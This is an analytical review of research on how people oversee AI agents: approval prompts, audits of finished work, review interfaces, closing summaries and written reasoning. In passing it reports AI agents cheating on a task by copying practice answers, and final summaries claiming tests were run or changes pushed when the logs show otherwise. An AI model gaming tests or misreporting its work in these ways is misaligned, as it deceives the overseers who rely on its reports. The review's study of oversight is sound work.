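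All of this compares the automatic check with typical users, not careful ones. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. That advice is consistent with the study if people see few of these prompts and take their time over them, but the study did not test those conditions.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

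In a software developer's short browser game, players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of the game. Many players came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and all had chosen to play.

The average player missed about a third of the threats, compared with the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed.

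| Kind of threat | Example | Players missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Contacting an unfamiliar server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading a file of passwords | 35.0% |

Players did better partly because about 34% of the commands were threats and they knew the aim was to find them. They caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. If the two sets of commands were at all similar, most of the testers could probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. Their failure would then be one of attention and expectation, which a better interface has some chance of fixing.

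Players most often missed a harmful version of `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The command looked ordinary, but the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the stored instructions it would run would send a report to an outside server. Across three commands of this type, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out. A designer could show the stored instructions in the prompt instead of the log, so that the user sees what will run before approving it.

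Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused to delete the `dist` folder 45% of the time, and 59% refused a harmless change to where the project gets its software packages. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The others caught every threat partly by refusing many safe commands too, which would make an agent much less useful.

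Some of the labels are debatable. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays a user's shell settings, which is harmless unless the user keeps passwords there, in which case it leaks them. The game's author admits that several commands were ambiguous without more context. This ambiguity is a flaw in the test, but it also occurs in real prompts.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

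As people get used to Claude Code, many stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

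Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate could also come from the switch to auto-approval alone. When the agent no longer stops for approval, users can correct it during a turn only by interrupting, so they have more reason to interrupt even if they aren't watching more closely.

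Users often interrupt coding agents for reasons unrelated to catching faults. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns alone. Without a count of the faults in those turns, the figures can't show whether experienced users catch more faults.

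Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. Among companies that build directly on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is much less practical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a fly laboratory

Approval prompts are best suited to actions that are harmful in themselves. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes faults that would never have shown up in an approval prompt. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well coding agents handle ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress and steering the agent before it starts.

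The auditing case involved videos of fruit flies under a small light that went on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its numbers were within the accepted range, so it passed the automatic test. When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, but on another set of videos the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

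The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, relied on a few simple plots to monitor the agent. In one task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so one line on the plot should rise as the other falls. If the lines didn't follow this pattern, Ryo could see at a glance, without reading any code, that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

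However, the plot won't reveal a shift of every label by one video frame. An agent can introduce this error by confusing programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one. The lines still alternate and the program runs without an error, but each label is attached to the wrong moment. Reviewers need to know which faults a quick visual check catches well and which it misses.

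The team disagreed about how much to steer the agent through its instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. Supplying a solution would be fine in ordinary use, but writing out every step takes much of the time the agent was meant to save.

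These cases come from one laboratory, with no count of how often such faults occur or how many the scientists missed. More approval prompts would not have helped, because each command would have looked like a routine request to run an analysis script, and a scientist could reasonably have approved them all.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. An approval prompt gives them a way to refuse an action but does little to meet the other requirements. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

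High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, so an agent that writes ordinary software will usually fall outside the rule. The Act as passed in 2024 applies the rule to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the current text may differ.

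### Ten minutes of review

According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. So reviewers have to either skim everything or spend longer on a few things.

Suppose that a reviewer has ten minutes for a session with 100 commands, one of which is dangerous. They could spend six seconds on each command, or let 95 run and spend two minutes on each of the other five. The calculation needs three more assumptions:

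- With six seconds, the reviewer catches the dangerous command 14% of the time. This is close to the rate in Anthropic's study, although the company does not report how long its testers spent on each prompt.
- With two minutes, they catch it 70% of the time. This is a guess.
- The dangerous command is among the five selected with probability *s*, which depends on how the software or the reviewer picks them.

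The longer look is better when *s* × 0.70 is greater than 0.14, so when *s* is above 20%.

| How the reviewer spends ten minutes | Caught | Missed because nobody looked | Missed despite a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six seconds on all 100 | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| Two minutes on five, chosen at random (*s* = 5%) | 3.5% | 95% | 1.5% |
| Two minutes on five, *s* = 20% | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Two minutes on five, *s* = 50% | 35% | 50% | 15% |
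| Two minutes on five, *s* = 90% | 63% | 10% | 27% |

Selection therefore doesn't have to be very good to beat a quick look at everything, but random selection is much worse than a quick look. The result also depends on the 70% chance of catching the danger in two minutes. If the danger is in a stored script that the reviewer can't see, that chance might be only 30%, and *s* would have to be above 47%.

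A coding agent could select commands for review by whether the user could undo them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from companies using its models were irreversible (for example, emailing a customer). At that rate, five reviews per 100 commands would usually be enough to cover every irreversible one. But Claude made these estimates, and software will sometimes misjudge whether an action is irreversible. Reading a password file may also look reversible, although it can be the first step in a leak.

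The automatic check could also select the commands that a person reviews. If it picked out 89% of dangerous commands and the person made the final decision on each, the two together would stop 0.89 × 0.70 = 62%, fewer than the 89% stopped if the check blocked them itself. The person would be useful mainly for rescuing safe commands that the check had wrongly stopped. To catch more dangerous ones, they would have to spend their ten minutes on commands that the check had allowed. Anthropic's testers caught 5% of those, but they were not given five prompts with two minutes for each. A study that gave one group those conditions could replace the guess of 70% with a measurement.

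## Laboratory studies of people checking an agent's finished work

Reviewers of finished work usually have minutes rather than seconds, and they can see both the result and the steps behind it. They still have to find the relevant information, notice that it reveals a fault, and correct the fault. An interface can make one of these tasks easier without making the others easier. Most recent experiments measure only one or two of the three tasks.

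Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, with 12 people in each. Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots and a live view of the browser. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser, and answer approval prompts for actions that can't be undone. In the first study, the researchers watched people use this interface. In the second, they tested three shorter displays of completed work, and in the third, they tested a new interface built from the parts that had worked best.

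### An assumption about aquarium tickets

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, compared with one of nine for the pizza order and five of ten for a list of tuna recipes.

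In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which was the most common fault. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

The saving is the price of day tickets for four visits minus the price of the passes. Suppose the agent guesses $6 too much for a child's ticket. The family buys that ticket four times, so the saving comes out $24 too high. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, because it is all correct. In the third study, nine of the twelve participants checked calculations like these, often while missing an error elsewhere.

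The answer also depended on choices the participants hadn't thought to make. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this differently, using the average, highest or weekend price. The aquarium also has separate prices for Washington residents, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent then failed to supply the resident prices they asked for.

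Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the agent tends to take the easiest path through a website. It consistently assumed that the user was not a resident on the aquarium's site, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, and that the user was a resident on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page. The agent's assumption varied with the page layout, even though only the user could say whether they were a resident. The researchers accepted such defaults as correct unless a participant had said otherwise.

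### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

In the second study, participants imagined that they had given the agent a question and come back to a finished answer. They judged whether it was right with the help of one of three displays:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation display gave a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
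- A specification listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as a fare search being set to Friday, and the list showed whether the agent had met it. An assumption is a choice that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

The full record was always available too. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

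| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

People with the specification did best on both the agent's correct answers and its wrong ones, so they weren't just more willing to reject answers. But each display came with its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly. If the errors shown with the specification happened to be easier to spot, the specification would look more effective than it is. Only three verdicts separate each display from the next. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some questions.

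The extra two minutes may also have helped. People found the specification disconnected from the agent's process and went back to the full record eight times when using it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

### How a sensible plan hides a faulty step

When people accepted a wrong answer, it was usually because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this mistake by showing the process at a level of detail where the agent was usually right. For example, one flowchart had a box for looking up reviews of six hikes, which would look the same if the agent had misread a review.

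Reading the process did expose some faults. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, even though the question required it. Another said they double-checked whenever the agent took a different approach than they would have. Comparing approaches this way can reveal a missing step, but not a step that the agent carried out badly. If the agent's plan matches the one the person checking would have made, the comparison will make them more confident even if the result is faulty.

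Supporting evidence reassured people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". The specification could at least show what the agent had failed to find. One participant said the other two displays gave an impression of confidence with little reason for it.

### An interface that made people faster and more confident

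For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions next to the full record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes for each.

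The effect sizes here are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. With the new interface, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster (*g* = −0.65), but overall accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they used the new interface (*g* = 0.85).

The published averages are detailed enough to recover the number of verdicts of each kind:

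| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught as many wrong answers with the new interface as without it. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they rejected two fewer right answers.

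The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less sure than people who accepted a right one, but this gap disappeared with the new interface. A manager could have used the gap to choose which approvals to check again.

All of these effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero, the interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, and the interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in ordinary use.

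The ticks are a plausible cause of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. One participant approved an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. All three came from the agent's account, so their agreement was weak evidence that the answer was right.

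### Whether software could write the lists

A real product would need software to write the requirements and assumptions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight AI models do a similar job on programming work. In one test, they deleted several requirements from a task's description, and the models had to find the choices in the finished program that the description no longer covered. Another test used about 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. The models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision the user had objected to.

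The best scores, out of 1, were 0.56 for the deleted requirements and 0.52 for the real sessions, even after software had grouped the related evidence for the models. Lists of this quality would leave out or misdescribe many of the choices users care about. Two of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants became suspicious when a list had few or no assumptions, but other people could easily find a short list reassuring.

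### Finding information in a long record

The gain in speed was the most encouraging result of the third study, and other new interfaces have produced similar gains. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that displays agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Clicking a desk opens separate views of the agent's actions, use of time, files and commands. Eight people each read the record of one run in AgentGUI and another in an existing dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run.

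Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though some of that gap comes from one participant who scored 50% with the dashboard. They rated AgentGUI as less demanding and less frustrating.

From the quiz questions, people knew what to look for, and they also got hints about where to find it. That was a fair way to compare two layouts, but an auditor doesn't get such a list. One of the runs contained a serious fault. The agent was asked to write instructions for answering medical questions, and it broke the rules of its task by copying the answers to the practice questions into them. It scored perfectly on the practice questions and 0.42 on the real test. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether people reading the record of this run would have noticed the cheating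 without a question to direct them.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to shorten the record that a person has to check. In 96 runs by web agents, they found that a person needed only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, dead ends and failed clicks. Their system picks out the pages that the agent relied on and reopens them as working web pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. For example, a user who asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit can see that the agent searched the wrong place and correct the location on the reopened page.

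In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced time and effort on the tasks that people completed correctly. That comparison excludes cases where a wrong answer fooled someone, so it provides little evidence about whether HANSEL helps people notice faults. The software also found only 86% of the pages that human readers had marked as evidence, and a missing page matters most when it contradicts the answer.

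### Silent defects in code

The programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of how people miss faults. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent that wrote the code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

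The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. In the third, it failed visibly, meaning it failed the checks and a comment explained what was wrong.

In one task, the agent had to total each gym member's charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges don't count. The faulty code ignored refunds, so if a member paid $40 and got $40 back, it returned $40 instead of $0. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. To find it, someone had to think of testing a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

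People fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of twelve people fixed the defect in the refunds, but only one of twelve fixed a timetable that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. Average confidence hardly varied between tasks, so people had little sense of which defects were hard to find.

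Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
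| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In most of the failures, people did check the code, but their checks could not have revealed the defect. Asking the agent to "check" its own work was typical. Requiring reviewers to run at least one test would have affected only the six tasks in the first row. A prompt that named an untested requirement, such as refunds, might have helped with those six tasks and the 28 in the next two rows.

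The second round supports this reading. People made extra checks in 91% of tasks with a silent defect, about the same as in the first round (92%). But their checks produced evidence of the defect in 57% of these tasks, up from 42%, and they recognised that evidence in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically reliable.

Between rounds, all participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One was surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. There was no group without feedback, so the improvement could have come from the feedback, practice or suspicion. Dissanayake and colleagues also report hits but not false alarms (how often people needlessly changed correct code).

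### Confidence, time and pauses

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), people rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. After the feedback, they were still about as confident when they failed.

Asking people to rate how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones. A drop below a reviewer's own usual rating might therefore be a useful warning sign, but a manager would learn very little from comparing two reviewers' ratings.

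Tasks in which people fixed the defect took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the difference is time spent repairing and retesting the code after finding the defect, and the experiment can't show how much of it came before the discovery. The result therefore doesn't show that people who missed the defect would have found it with five more minutes.

People also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, though some of the pauses could have been spent waiting for the agent. Counts of keystrokes and mouse movements didn't distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements and heart rate didn't do so reliably. Software that treats activity as a sign of careful review would therefore miss much of the useful work. Rewarding pauses would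 be no better, since a reviewer can also pause to look at their phone.

Participants who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Attention after a visible failure

Several participants said that an obvious failure made them check later work more carefully. The order of the tasks allowed a rough test of this. When the silent defect came directly after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure renewed people's attention and that a single success was enough for it to lapse.

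The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and it remained after adjustment for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The overall figures are another reason for doubt. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. If renewed attention faded after one correct task, the six people should have fallen back to about 39%, but they did far worse. It is hard to see why one correct task would lower their performance that much, so chance or lower skill among the six seems likelier. The before-and-after comparison is also imperfect because everyone in the second round had already met a visible failure in the first.

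The published counts don't quite agree, either. A rate of 40% in 35 tasks means 14 fixed defects, but the reported counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the group of six, that group fixed 2 of 11, and a standard test on the counts gives a *p* of about 0.14. A proper experiment would randomly vary how many correct tasks follow a failure, with many more people in each condition. Until someone runs it, designers shouldn't rely on an occasional visible failure to keep reviewers alert, or assume that its effect is gone after one task.

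### Correcting the fault

People who notice a fault don't always correct it. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but decided that was good enough, which is reasonable when choosing what to cook for dinner. Others wanted to correct a fault but had no easy way to do so. They asked for a way to return to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

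Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent for Microsoft Excel that starts with a list of requirements the user can edit. It then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. Users can correct that step alone, and the agent redoes whatever depends on it. Sixteen people used both this agent and an ordinary one. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part in the work revealed errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed, and that people need to be involved in decisions as the agent makes them.

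This is plausible for an error like the estimated child's ticket, which is easy to see when the agent makes it and hard to see in the total. But people's impressions of what they would otherwise have missed are weak evidence. A stronger test would have a second group review the same spreadsheets, with the same errors, at the end. Zhang and colleagues also make a fair objection to this kind of design, that people delegate work so they don't have to follow it.

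Correcting an agent while it works isn't necessarily easy either. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping or correcting a visible problematic action by nearly as much.

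Interviews suggested that whether people stepped in depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether they recognized, at the time, that a risky moment called for their judgment. So measuring only the final harm could make a planning screen appear to improve people's supervision when it mainly gave them fewer problems to catch. To separate the two effects, researchers could make the agent take the same bad action under every strategy and count how many people stop it.

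## Studies of how people judge long answers, summaries and written reasoning

A reviewer can check all of a short Python function, but agents also produce 40-page reports and transcripts of several thousand lines. A reader with half an hour has to take most of that text on trust, so they judge it by what is easy to see, such as its length, the agent's closing summary, its written reasoning, or the passages the interface highlights. These features can look much the same whether the work is sound or faulty.

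### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an explanation affects people's trust in an answer. They asked 179 people each to judge 40 AI answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and others with a short one (24 to 34 words). The rest were a single sentence of about nine words that gave the answer and how sure the model was.

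People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than with the sentence alone, and more confident still with a long explanation. But the longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the sentence alone.

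The experiment can't separate length from content, because a longer explanation also gives more reasons. Most participants lacked the knowledge to test those reasons, and an expert might have made better use of them. Still, a reader who can't verify most of a long report is in a similar position. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people mistake the polish of confident, fluent text for reliability.

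The stated level of certainty also had a strong effect. The explanations began with "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of the probability the model assigned to its answer, and people were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the wording matched the model's probability, they found that people told right from wrong answers better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so it needs a direct test, but it suggests that an accurate statement of doubt helps readers more than additional reasons do.

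### What closing summaries leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of about 5,100 sessions by real developers. Software, not the agent, records these logs. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions.

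That figure doesn't show that the summaries were bad, because any summary has to leave most things out, and a session may cover several requests while the last message describes only the final one. A second test has a similar problem. An AI model read only the final message and listed the kinds of action it implied, and its lists averaged 0.20 out of 1 when scored against the log. But a fully accurate list of four actions out of 59 would score only about 0.13, so the low average mostly reflects the length of the messages.

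In one final message, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched through the test files and never run a test. In another, it reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. Someone who read only these messages would have missed both problems.

A human coder checked 99 claims that simple software rules had failed to match to the log, and found no supporting action for 63. These claims were harder to match, so the share of unsupported claims overall is probably lower. A small AI model from 2025 judged the same claims and accepted 37 of the 63. Automatic checks like this can therefore accept too many unsupported claims, though a current model might do better.

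The summaries were also only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where developers later changed or deleted the agent's code than in other sessions. An unusually thin summary therefore gives a reviewer little warning.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether summaries drift towards the agent's plan. They sorted the steps in each plan, log and summary into six types, such as reading and writing files, and compared the sequences. When agents followed their plans, the summaries tended to match the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). For example, an agent might plan to test its code, skip the test and still mention testing in its summary.

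This pattern is worrying, but the measure is crude. Most summaries contained only a few claims, and both of the correlated measures depend on the same log. If the software misclassified a log's actions, the log would look different from both the plan and the summary, and that alone would produce some of the correlation.

### Whether people understand written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can run to many pages, and it looks like an account of how the model reached its conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in the reasoning influenced later ones. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from the altered text. If a later sentence then changed in meaning, it depended on the removed sentence.

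Eighty people answered 50 questions about reasoning on simple maths problems. For each question, they chose which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Where at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right on only 40% of the questions.

One of the questions shows why this was so hard. A model working out how far a runner sprints in a week wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice for the earlier sentence this depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Readers might expect it to be the sentence that gave the distance, but the distance was also in the original problem, so the model could still find it when that sentence was removed.

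People could have followed the arithmetic perfectly and still failed this test. The result therefore matters more to an auditor who wants to know why an agent did something than to a reviewer checking whether an answer follows from the reasoning. An auditor who reads that an agent "needed" a password may explain its behaviour in a way that is plausible but has little to do with what caused it.

People were no more accurate when they took longer over a question. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) likewise found almost no correlation (0.10) between time and accuracy when people checked facts. But people may spend longer on harder questions, which would hide some benefit of careful reading.

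### Whether written reasoning improves judgment

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people AI answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The last column is calculated from the other two.

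| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against the answer improve their judgment. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted more right answers. Overall, they judged correctly 60% of the time, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so chance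 could easily explain differences of about seven points, including the drop in wrong answers accepted by people who saw both sides.

When people said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They seem to have mistaken their sense of understanding for evidence that the answer was right.

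Other experiments have found clearer harm. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that people assessing tutoring were more likely to follow wrong AI suggestions when they saw written reasoning, but that highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference. The effect of showing reasoning probably depends on whether readers can check it against something else.

### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind researchers tried leaving out the AI's reasoning and showing only the evidence it had found. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this work. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right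 only about 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably lower than with no assistance |

The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The verdict and reasoning helped more when the assistant was right but misled people when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also showed one group a write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. This made no reliable difference whether the assistant was right or wrong, which is another reason to be cautious about the benefit that Palod and colleagues report for arguments on both sides.

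In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and those with no assistance got 83% of all the sentences right, up from 75%. The quotations no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate. A company that tests an aid on new reviewers should test it again after they have had some practice.

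Readers also have to look at the evidence. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10–28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents, each one click away, on the same page as an AI's verdict on a factual claim, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. The cost-benefit account of checking would predict this result, although the studies also differed in other ways.

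Explanations made people less likely to check every document. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also read an explanation. Yet the groups were about equally likely to accept a wrong verdict, and did so 36% of the time overall. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much access to them reduced that figure. The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

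### Answers split into steps

A long answer might be easier to check in small pieces. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solutions to maths problems into steps, each containing everything needed to check it. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it relied on. Eighty people each judged four solutions, two of them wrong, in either this format or ordinary text.

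People rated solutions split into steps as more useful and easier to use than ordinary text, but judged 62% of them correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary text. Only 13 of the 37 people given the steps recognised any wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 given ordinary text. Chance could explain both differences. The format made solutions about three times as long because each step had to repeat its context, and the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

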